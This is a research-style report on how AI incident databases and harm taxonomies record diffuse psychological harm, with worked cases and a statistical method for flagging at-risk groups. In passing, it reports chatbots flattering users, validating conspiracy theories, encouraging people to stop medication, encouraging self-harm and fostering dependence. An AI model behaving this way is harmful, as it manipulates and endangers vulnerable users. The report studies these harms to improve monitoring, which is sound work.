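# Recording Diffuse Psychological Harm in AI Incident Reporting and Evaluation

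## What diffuse psychological harm is and what a harm record contains

Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental state or functioning, ranging from brief distress to diagnosable mental illness. It is diffuse when it affects many people slightly, or builds up so gradually that no single event marks it. AI systems can cause both kinds of diffuse harm. A steady supply of convincing fake videos can make millions of viewers slightly less sure of what they see, and months of conversation with a chatbot can leave a lonely user more isolated.

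Much of what governments and researchers know about harm from AI comes from incident reporting, a practice that aviation, medicine and computer security developed first. An incident database is a public collection of such reports, which its compilers take mostly from the news. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), a catalogue of harms and near harms, in the hope of making repeats less likely, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is an independent, open collection run in the public interest. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated service that uses language models to find AI-related harms and dangers in the daily news (*Overview and methodology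 of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), though AIM's total includes many duplicates.

These databases mostly record harm as one entry per event. That format suits a car crash better than it suits humiliation, dependence or doubt, for reasons that depend on the kind of harm.

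### Distress, impaired functioning and disorder

Distress is a painful feeling such as fear, shame or grief. Everyone feels it, it is often a reasonable response to events, and it usually passes. Impaired functioning means that a person can no longer sleep, study, work or keep up friendships as they used to. A disorder is a pattern of symptoms that meets published criteria for kind, number and duration. For most disorders, the criteria also require marked distress or impairment.

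Distress, impairment and disorder don't always occur together, so they don't form a single scale of severity. A bereaved person can be in severe distress without having a disorder, and someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may be neglecting work and friends while feeling content. The evidence for each also differs. Researchers learn about distress mainly by asking people, about impairment from things like school attendance or hours of sleep, and about disorder from clinical records, which exist only for people who sought care.

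Humiliation begins as distress, the feeling of having lost other people's respect. Part of the damage lies outside the victim, in how other people now see and treat them, and it can outlast the distress. Humiliation becomes impairment when, for example, a pupil stops going to school, and it can lead to a disorder such as depression.

Lost trust is harder to classify because it is a change in what someone believes and may cause no distress. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists "loss of trust or belief" separately from mental harm. SCSP, an American think tank, includes undermined trust in institutions in a table of psychological and emotional injuries. Neither classification establishes when lost trust is harmful. Someone who used to believe every video and now checks the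 source has lost trust, but their judgement has improved. Lost trust looks more like psychological harm when it impairs a person's functioning, for instance when they can no longer accept good evidence or when they withdraw from people they had good reason to rely on.

### Two senses of "diffuse"

Suppose a service with 100 million users leaves one in a hundred of them mildly upset each month. That makes a million upsets a month, none of them serious enough for someone to fill in a form or for a journalist to write about. Better reporting habits would not help much, since each report would be trivial on its own. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell AIID's editors to look for something beyond "ordinary friction". That rule is sensible for a single case, but it would exclude every one of these upsets. Harm spread over many people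 shows up only in totals, such as a survey, a company's usage figures, or a comparison of the population before and after.

Harm that builds up in one person is difficult to record for a different reason. The result may be grave, and the person or the family may be eager to report it, but they can't say what happened and when, because no single message did the damage. There will also have been other possible causes during the same months, such as a break-up, an exam or pre-existing depression, and blaming the chatbot requires some idea of how the person would have fared without it. Finding that out takes repeated observation of the same people, ideally from before they began using the chatbot.

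Harm can be diffuse because it is spread faintly across many people or because it develops slowly in each person, and a method that solves one of these measurement problems may not solve the other. By surveying a million users on a single day, researchers could measure a faint effect across all of them, but they could not distinguish users who had declined from those who were already unwell. A careful history of one user could show the decline but not how common it is. Some harms are diffuse in both senses, as when an app slowly worsens the mental health of each of its millions of users.

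People who work with incident data know about this weakness. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of AIID's incidents one at a time, and MIT warns that it therefore misses diffuse harms that accumulate across many events. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harm is "too diffuse, private or personal to be reported", so only surveys and the companies' own data will reveal it.

### What counts as an incident

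The OECD's definitions are the nearest thing to an international standard. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- (a) injury to people or damage to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
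- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard basic rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to the environment, to communities or to property.

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the harm has not happened and the event or series of events "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses are hazards under this scheme, whereas AIID's definition of an incident includes both harm and near harm.

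Perset and Aranda note that harm to health in (a) includes psychological harm and harm to mental health. Another note places damage to an individual's reputation under (c), along with hate speech and disinformation. A pupil's humiliation could therefore fall under either (a) or (c). Lost trust has no obvious category, but harm to communities in (d) is perhaps the most likely.

Perset and Aranda explain that the phrase "series of events" is meant to allow for cumulative harm, in which smaller incidents may add up to a serious one. They also list "cumulative effects" among the dimensions by which a reporting system might describe a harm. But in their explanation each small incident is already a harm, whereas months of chatbot conversation may consist almost entirely of exchanges that would have hurt nobody on their own. The definition is broad enough to include such a case, especially with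 the word "circumstance" in it, but whoever applies it has to decide where the series begins and ends. AIID's editors have a little less latitude, because Atherton and McGregor require a specific event or a "traceable episode".

### Tangible and intangible harm

Even a psychological harm with a clear date is hard to verify, because nobody can see it. Hoffmann and Frase base their framework on the distinction between tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a lost wage, is material, so a bystander can watch it happen, check it afterwards and be certain whether it occurred. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly, although its cause or consequences may be visible.

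One example is a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. An adult in the room could see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm. The harm might occur even if the child never cried or no adult was there. A broken arm could still be examined a day later, but there would be very little left to check in this case.

Tears in this example are a proxy measure, a countable stand-in for a harm that can't be counted directly. Counting them can overstate the harm, because a child may cry when a parent takes the tablet away, or understate it, because the most frightened child may go quiet. Construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it stands for, is usually the weak point in measuring intangible harm. Sometimes the consequences are firmer evidence than the reaction. Hoffmann and Frase point out that psychological harm can lead to medical bills, which are a tangible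 financial loss.

People also disagree about whether an intangible harm took place at all. CSET's staff spent about a year coding roughly 100 AIID incidents, and they agreed most readily on deaths and much less on intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-controlled camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball during a match in October 2020. Hoffmann and Frase see arguments both for treating this as an inconvenience to viewers and for treating it as emotional distress to the referee. They separate tangible from intangible harm so that data on tangible harm stays consistent between organisations. CSET's own coding scheme for AIID left psychological harm to a possible later edition.

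### What a usable record needs

Hoffmann and Frase's definition of AI harm requires that someone or something experienced harm, or a realistic prospect of it, that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The system need not be the only cause, as long as the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. To be useful for setting priorities, a record therefore has to state whom the system harmed, how, and what links the harm to the system. It also has to state how severe the harm was and how many others faced the same risk, which Hoffmann and Frase left to future work.

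Exposure is the number of people, conversations or uses in which the harm could have occurred. News reports seldom give it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, in which the closest field is an optional one for breadth of deployment. Without exposure, a rising count of harms is almost impossible to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failures grew by two thirds, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent. A count of failures alone would have hidden this improvement. The figures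 are rough because they extend OpenAI's data to every other company's chatbot.

### Three types of case

A pupil discovers that classmates have used an AI tool to make a fake nude image of her and have shared it. She is a non-user, meaning someone harmed by a system she never used. Hoffmann and Frase call such material deepfake pornography. They class it as an intangible harm to reputation and mental state, and as misuse, because the software did what its user wanted. Of the three cases, this one looks most like an ordinary incident, with a victim, a culprit and a date. The harm becomes diffuse because similar cases occur at many schools and the image keeps circulating.

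The next case is a user who grows dependent on a companion chatbot, a program designed for conversation that feels personal. He talks to it for a few minutes a day, then for hours, and over several months he stops seeing friends. Many people are exposed to this risk. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, 12 percent of them specifically for emotional support.

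Finally, a public that has seen many fakes begins to doubt genuine recordings. Each person's doubt is slight, and there may be no identifiable victim. AIID's editors can record the harmed interest as "epistemic integrity", roughly the soundness of what people know. Such doubt is a standing condition, meaning an ongoing harm across a population with no clear start or end.

| What the record needs | Pupil in a fake nude image | User dependent on a companion chatbot | Public that doubts genuine recordings |
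|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered the harm | One pupil, a non-user | One user, perhaps also the family | Nobody in particular |
| In what way | Humiliation before classmates | Dependence and withdrawal from other people | Loss of trust in true evidence |
| How badly | From days of distress to lasting avoidance of school | Hard to grade, since the user may enjoy the conversations | Slight for each person, possibly serious in total |
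| How many others were at risk | Pupils whose photographs classmates can obtain | People who use such apps as heavily | Almost everyone who watches video online |
| What links the harm to AI | A tool produced the image at a classmate's request | Chat logs, which cannot show how the user would have fared otherwise | Indirect: AI made the fakes, not the recordings that people now doubt |

*Risk of What*, a paper on the proper scope of AI safety, argues that the field should include psychological harm but not systemic harm, because the wider scope "presents intractable practical challenges" for existing safety methods. By that standard, harm to the pupil and the chatbot user falls within AI safety, and harm to the doubting public probably falls outside it. This is a fair point about what safety engineers can handle, but it is a weaker argument against measuring systemic harm, since a survey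 may be able to track a loss of trust that no safety engineer could trace to a particular system.

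## How a harm reaches an incident database, and where reports are lost

Before a psychological harm can enter an incident database, someone has to notice it, connect it with AI, keep some trace of it and tell somebody else. Mengesha and colleagues describe this route as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm occurs, and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
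3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Disadvantages at the six filters multiply. Suppose that nine in ten robotaxi crashes pass each filter, but only three in ten cases of chatbot dependence do. About 53 percent of the crashes would then reach the database, but only 0.07 percent of the dependence cases. A threefold disadvantage at each filter would become a 729-fold disadvantage overall. The real pass rates are unknown, so Mengesha and colleagues can only judge which harms are likely to get through. They consider acute, dramatic harm to vocal English-speaking victims the most likely, and slow, subtle, diffuse harm the least likely.

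### A companion-chatbot user at each filter

Someone who uses a companion chatbot and stops seeing friends over several months may not notice any harm, since they enjoy the conversations. Their family see less of them, but the change is too gradual for any one day to cause alarm. Many such cases are probably lost at the detection stage because nobody recognizes a harm to report.

If his mother does become worried, she has to connect his withdrawal with the app. She may blame a break-up or depression instead, and she may be partly right. Looking for an "AI failure" doesn't help her either, because a companion app that keeps a user talking for hours may be working as its designers intended.

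The company probably stores the user's messages, but these cover only his conversations with the chatbot. The harm took place in the rest of his life, which nobody was recording. If he goes to a doctor, the doctor may record depression without mentioning a chatbot.

Most of the remaining cases probably drop out at disclosure. The company has little reason to publish the log, the doctor has a duty of confidentiality, and the user would have to tell a stranger that he had come to prefer a piece of software to his friends. Even if he posts about it online, the case will be recorded only if a journalist or a database contributor comes across the post, and journalists are more likely to write about a death or a lawsuit than about a man who stays at home.

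AIID's scope includes psychological harm, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors handling chatbot cases to look for signs such as "repeated harmful interaction" and psychological injury. If nobody knows when the harm began, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report. A well-documented account of his decline could therefore enter the database, but probably nobody will write one.

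Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident databases, AIM and AIID, for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general pattern. All three involved physical harm (suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm). AIID had 12 matches, six of which concerned individual people. Both counts are far below the 4 million conversations in which they estimate a chatbot replied badly that year. That comparison exaggerates how many reports are lost, because a bad reply doesn't always hurt anyone.

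### How the databases find and admit incidents

AIID depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to it, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they have read about an incident, though some set up keyword alerts or use language models and translation software to search more widely. They also submit court filings, academic articles and social media posts.

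A human editor then asks five questions that Atherton and McGregor set out. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help to cause the harm? Is there harm or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Is the evidence adequate? Even without press coverage, a first-hand social media post can serve as the main source if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it.

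The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes its material from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and AIM uses the most common label. Software compares every new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to catch repeats. The OECD has given two figures for the number of incidents and hazards this process finds each day, around 10 and around 30.

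AIM's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. This works for a car crash, which gets most of its news coverage right away. But lawsuits and long magazine investigations about psychological harm often come months later, so one suicide can appear as several events. AIM also misses slow declines that no newspaper covered.

Articles about a general pattern also get through AIM's filters, as the self-harm search showed. Because of them, AIM covers diffuse harm that is mostly missing from AIID, but the number of articles about a trend is a poor measure of how many people it has hurt. That number also depends on what interests editors. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD analysis, sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, including child safety and synthetic media, and finds that some take up a growing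 share of coverage while others shrink or come and go. A theme's share of coverage can fall even while the harm behind it grows.

AIAAIC defines an incident as "sudden". Read strictly, this excludes months of growing dependence, however bad the result, and includes only a crisis at the end, such as a suicide attempt. The OECD's term "circumstance" and AIID's "traceable episode" are less restrictive. AIAAIC also collects controversies, so it may record a slow harm once people argue about it in public.

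Language is another source of bias. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of the reports in AIID were in English. Contributors now have translation software, but Mengesha and colleagues still find that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English. This bias probably matters more for humiliation than for crashes. Paeth and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that intangible harm often depends on social norms and cultural context. A fake image that would embarrass someone in one country could end their marriage or put them in danger in another.

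### Aggregate harms and uncertain causes

AIID's editors have long had trouble with harms that are not events. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, published two years after the database launched, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described their definition of an incident as "eventy". Submissions that didn't meet this definition had built up in the review queue. AIID now files them as "issues", a category for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.

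In 2024 the editors still accepted some harms that were visible only across thousands of people. Paeth and colleagues give the example of an entry about YouTube, whose recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election result. It was unclear whether any single viewer had been harmed. The editors indexed such cases anyway, but conceded that these were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

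Atherton and McGregor's guide of October 2026 defines incidents more narrowly. A study that reports a pattern without identifiable events now counts as an issue, not an incident, and so does a statistical disparity on its own. The YouTube entry might not qualify as an incident today, and a survey showing that people had stopped trusting genuine videos almost certainly wouldn't. A bounded disinformation campaign could still qualify, with the public as the harmed party.

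A good argument for the narrower rule is that a database that mixes entries about broad patterns with individual cases can't produce a meaningful count of either. When Mengesha and colleagues added up the harm in AIID's 12 self-harm matches for 2025, they got between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all from two entries that described a broad pattern. The drawback is that the narrower rule puts an ongoing harm to a million people in the same category as a software flaw that nobody has exploited.

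A harm can be hard to date even when the victims are known. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues can't say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. They also see a tension between recording the whole scandal as one entry and recording a separate entry for each family.

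Causes are even harder to establish, because nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain even if the law forces companies to report. AIID deals with this by recording allegations instead of judging them, and its editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly". Some entries also carry a separate analysis of technical failures, in which annotators mark each suspected cause as "known" or "potential". This analysis helps when a car has braked unexpectedly, but not when a depressed man has come to harm after using a chatbot. The software may have worked perfectly, and the open question is whether he would have come to harm without it.

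### Reports from the people affected

Incident databases could also draw on sources other than news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems through which companies, users, victims and anyone else with knowledge of an incident can inform the institutions that oversee AI products. Such reports would not depend on journalists, so they could avoid much of the capture problem. In the United States, for example, anyone can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

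How an agency handles a complaint matters as much as whether someone makes it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to reply. Customers get answers, and academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have found several. Detecting a faint harm spread over many chatbot users would require the VAERS approach. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

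Social media has partly filled the gap. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises, with "spiritual delusions" that seemed to have grown over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered these stories, but no comparably quick action followed.

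One explanation is that a bad update is easier to undo than a delusion. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the platforms mattered too. Likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem, while Reddit threads and magazine features covered one person's story at a time. The flattery was also funny and easy to show in a screenshot, unlike a slow decline over several weeks.

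Even so, a large enough number of posts can show a gradual change. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers then tested a monitoring method on the same posts as if they were arriving live. It would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the complaints that led to the update's withdrawal.

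This is encouraging for early warning, but the method detected emotional engagement, which many of those users may have been happy with. Reddit's users are also younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the population. The researchers left out deleted posts and posts with fewer than two comments. Both are sensible ways to clean the data, but they would also remove posts that people deleted out of regret and posts that nobody answered.

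Support groups that collect accounts from users and families may hear from people who would never write to a regulator, because it is easier to confide in someone who has been through the same thing. These accounts can be detailed enough to show how a person's decline unfolded, but not how common such declines are, since people join these groups only after they have come to blame the chatbot.

Shame keeps some victims from reporting. A pupil who reports a fake nude image has to describe it to adults, and perhaps show it to them, which repeats part of the humiliation. A chatbot user may fear ridicule, or losing the companion if the company changes it. Others don't know they have anything to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite a study in which people examining algorithms were unsure whether what they saw counted as harm, especially when they didn't know how other people had fared. A reporting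 form could therefore accept accounts from relatives and accounts that cover a longer period. One example from Dai, Raji and colleagues is a report that a chatbot has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one".

### Testing a stream of reports for a group at higher risk

Suppose that a regulator did collect such reports. Most users would still never file one, so the number of reports would not reveal the number of people harmed. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way round this. They ask whether some group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people who use the system. The method has five steps:

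1. Choose one system, one harmful event and a set of groups, which may overlap (women, people under 30, women under 30).
2. Find each group's share of everyone who uses the system.
3. Decide how over-represented a group must be to cause concern. This factor is called β, so β = 2 means twice its share of users.
4. Each time a report arrives, update a running score for every group.
5. Flag a group when its score crosses a threshold.

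An analyst who checks many groups after every report will eventually see a false pattern. One version of the test limits this risk by treating the reports as a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group were over-represented by exactly β. If the true figure is β or less, the stake should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. If the analyst flags a group only when its stake reaches 290, the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups is at most 10 percent, however long the test runs.

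A flagged group may simply be more willing to report. Its over-representation is the product of two ratios: how often its members suffer the harm compared with the average user, and how many reports they file per harm compared with the average. If the second ratio is at most *b*, then

relative risk ≥ β / *b*.

For instance, if a group makes up at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports and files at most 1.25 times the usual number of reports per harm, its members suffer the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. *b* can't be calculated from the reports, so the analyst has to assume it or estimate it from other evidence.

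Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers had an advantage because case studies had already pointed to myocarditis.

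Their other trial used American mortgage applications from 2019, with simulated complaints from rejected applicants. An applicant was harmed if they were refused a loan despite having healthy finances. Even when the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the groups that the betting version flagged first had, on average, at least 1.65 times the normal risk. But the test took far longer when the researchers raised β, the degree of over-representation required to flag a group. When healthy applicants complained most, it needed an average of about 640 reports at β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 at β = 1.8.

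### Whether the test could work for distress

Dai, Gradu and colleagues have not tried the test on distress, and the existing databases couldn't supply the data. The researchers explicitly exclude accident catalogues because the test needs individual experiences of one particular system. Applying it to distress would require a reporting channel for a single system, such as one companion app, and a breakdown of that app's users.

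If teenagers are 10 percent of the app's users but file 25 percent of the distress reports, they file 2.5 times their share. Their risk is also 2.5 times the average if they report each harm as often as adults do. It is 1.25 times the average if they file twice the average number of reports per harm, and 5 times the average if embarrassment leads them to file half the average number. If men suffer twice the average harm but shame leads them to file half the average number of reports per harm, they would file exactly their expected share of reports, and the test would not flag them.

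Reporting habits may also change while the test is running. After a news story about a teenager's death, many parents might report things they had put down to adolescence, and teenagers' share of the reports would jump without any change in the app. Myocarditis reports can also surge after publicity, but doctors can check whether the heart is inflamed. They have no such check for distress, which also comes in degrees, while the test requires a yes or a no.

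A more basic limit is that the test only finds differences between groups. If an app makes all its users slightly lonelier, every group will file roughly its expected share of reports and the test will not detect the harm. Choosing groups that are not demographic would partly address this. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be model versions or hours of use per day. If users of one version filed far more than their expected share of reports, there would be reason to investigate that version, even if the total amount of distress remained unknown.

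Only the company knows how many people use each version, or for how long. Dai, Raji and colleagues observe that a company running its own reporting system has the most information but can ignore the results, while an outside body can apply pressure but knows little beyond what is in the reports. A regulator would probably have to require companies to hand over the usage figures.

The test fits fake nude images of pupils better, because the people at risk are pupils rather than users of the software, and school enrolment figures already give their numbers by age, sex and district. A national helpline could use the test to find districts with unusually many reports, if pupils in different districts are about equally willing to call. The test doesn't fit public doubt about genuine recordings at all, because someone who trusts video slightly less than last year has no experience to report.

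## How harm taxonomies classify humiliation, distress and lost trust

Before anyone can count the harms in an incident database, someone has to label them using a harm taxonomy. The taxonomy's designers decide which labels exist, how many one incident can have, and which takes priority when several fit. For the same set of incidents, these choices alone can nearly double the share classified as psychological.

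### Why CSET stopped recording psychological harm

Hoffmann and Frase designed their framework as a template, so each organisation that uses it chooses and defines its own categories. In CSET's 2023 version for AIID, coders look for three kinds of tangible harm: physical injury, financial loss and physical damage. Even scraped skin counts as an injury. They also record three kinds of intangible harm:

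- detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech;
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race;
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms.

CSET's coders have no label for psychological harm, so their data include minor physical injuries but not prolonged fear. Hoffmann and Frase explain that they chose the three types of intangible harm because they occur fairly often in AIID, they interest policymakers and AI researchers, and coders can judge with enough certainty whether they occurred.

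Rarity doesn't explain why CSET left out psychological harm. The first edition of its taxonomy, from 2021, had a label for it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 18 incidents with that label, out of roughly 100 that CSET coded. It lists 17 for physical harm and 16 for harm to civil liberties.

A more likely reason is that such cases are hard to judge. Coders could not determine whether the Scottish referee had suffered distress when a camera mistook his head for the ball, but they can usually confirm that a hateful post exists. Its existence doesn't show that it hurt anyone, though. The label "detrimental content" describes a possible cause of harm, and coders apply it reliably partly because they don't have to judge the effect on the reader.

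For tangible harm, CSET's coders need a specific victim whom someone could potentially identify, whereas for intangible harm they need only a group they can describe, such as the people whose photographs a company used to train an image generator. This looser rule suits diffuse harm, but coders can apply it only to the three types on the list.

Finally, CSET dropped the distinction between actual and potential harm for intangible types. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the coder records actual harm. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a sign that harm could occur later. Hoffmann and Frase found these distinctions much harder to make for intangible harm, and AIID's reports often lacked the necessary detail. For example, if a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate but never shares it, this could be a near miss,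 or it could already have done harm if the classmate knows about the image.

This was a reasonable response to thin evidence, but a total of CSET's intangible harms can include people who were only at risk, so it doesn't measure how many were hurt.

### How researchers labelled generative AI incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used many more labels. They collected 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC that involved generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. They sorted the harms into 41 types within 12 categories, one of which was psychological. Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the slides for a talk about the study, break down the 69 psychological codes:

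| Type of psychological harm | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| Sexualization | 46 |
| Harassment, abuse or intimidation | 12 |
| Emotional distress | 5 |
| Coercion or manipulation | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 |

Most of these labels describe what someone did to the victim. Only seven of the 69 codes, those for distress, over-reliance and addiction, describe the victim's mental state or behaviour, and humiliation is not among the 41 types. This probably reflects what news reports contain. Without interviewing the victim, a journalist can establish that someone made a pornographic fake of her, but not how she felt about it.

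The coding rules may also have reduced the number of distress codes. Li and colleagues allowed at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe based on how many people were affected and how bad the harm could be. A fake video of a politician might involve impersonation, election interference and humiliation. Coders would probably leave out humiliation because it affects a single person.

The limit can't be the whole explanation. The codes in all 12 categories add up to about 800, or 1.6 per incident, so many incidents had room for another label.

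When a report didn't show whether anyone had been hurt, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered badly. This keeps poorly documented cases in the data, but it means the counts mix confirmed and assumed harm.

Lost trust appears under three categories other than psychological harm. There are 58 codes for "loss of confidence/trust" under reputational harm, six for eroded trust in public information and four for lost trust in institutions. Together they nearly equal the psychological total, but the 58 reputational codes probably measure harm to the standing of whoever is no longer trusted. One of the slides' examples of reputational harm is a Colorado lawyer who lost other people's trust after citing court cases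 that ChatGPT had invented. Public doubt about genuine recordings fits best among the six codes for trust in public information.

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system. They warn that this balance might change if the databases captured cumulative harms such as addiction and isolation, which may fall mainly on users. They deliberately avoided guessing at such long-term effects when coding incidents.

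### How researchers labelled incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving people under 18. It labels each incident once for harm to an individual and once for harm to a wider population or institution. For 112 incidents, the reports contained too little information to label the individual harm. Of the remaining 1,219, it classes 409 as psychological, the second-largest category after "representation, dignity and social identity", with 475.

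The most common types of psychological harm were addiction or compulsive use (79 cases), self-harm (69), deteriorating health (66) and exposure to toxic content (62). Emotional distress accounted for 36 cases.

Li and colleagues recorded only one case of addiction. Age probably explains part of the difference, but the two collections also cover different material. Jiao and colleagues included recommendation algorithms, such as the one that selects videos on TikTok, and took 1,143 of their incidents from the OECD's AIM, which includes articles about general patterns of harm. Li and colleagues excluded AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

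Jiao and colleagues never used some of the labels in their codebook, including "anxiety / distress". That label was largely redundant because "emotional distress" already covered acute distress, anxiety and trauma, so some of the children may still have been anxious.

They also never used the label "erosion of trust in public information". This is again weak evidence that the harm was absent, because each incident could have only one label for wider harm, and 467 incidents received "toxic content". A collection restricted to incidents involving children is also unlikely to capture a general loss of trust in video.

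### The same case under different taxonomies

In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which circulated in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues label the harm to the girls sexualization and place it under dignity, because the harm lies in how others see the child and she never interacted with the software herself.

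Li and colleagues classify sexualization as psychological harm, while Jiao and colleagues classify it as harm to dignity. Moving Jiao and colleagues' 316 sexualization cases to the psychological category would raise its total from 409 to 725, or from 34 to 59 percent of the incidents with an individual harm label, and reduce the dignity total from 475 to 159.

Both placements are defensible, but a coder who can choose only one label must leave out either the victim's distress or her loss of standing. Someone who reads only the psychological total may then wrongly conclude that fake nudes cause no psychological harm, or that they cause most of it.

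Another worked case concerns a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a several-month relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues code this as loss of life, under physical harm, because they classify harm by the reported outcome. They record what came before the death in a separate field for the main failure, where they enter "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". Anthropomorphic design makes software seem human. They also use the case to argue for safety tests that cover whole sessions instead of single replies.

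Elsewhere, however, the paper lists the same boy's case as a representative example of psychological harm. This is understandable, since the case fits both categories, but it suggests that even a taxonomy's designers can find it hard to follow a rule that allows only one label.

In the remaining worked case, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. Jiao and colleagues code the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, since he had no bodily injury. He may well have been terrified and humiliated, but none of the three worked cases, including this one, adds to the total for psychological harm.

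The separate field for failures recovers some of this information. Jiao and colleagues identify overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design as the main failure in 146 incidents, but only 49 of these have a psychological label for the individual harm. Anyone who searched for the effects of human-like chatbots under "psychological" would miss about two thirds of the relevant incidents.

There is still a good case for using one label, because each incident is counted once and the categories add up to the number of labelled incidents. Giving priority to a death also makes sense for finding the incidents with the gravest outcomes, but less so for learning how a chatbot affected someone's mind before they died.

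### Categories built from users' own accounts

Researchers who start with users' accounts find kinds of distress that rarely reach the news. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems who had suffered a negative psychological effect from using a chatbot. They analysed 290 episodes and grouped their findings into 21 psychological impacts, 19 chatbot behaviours and 15 kinds of personal context.

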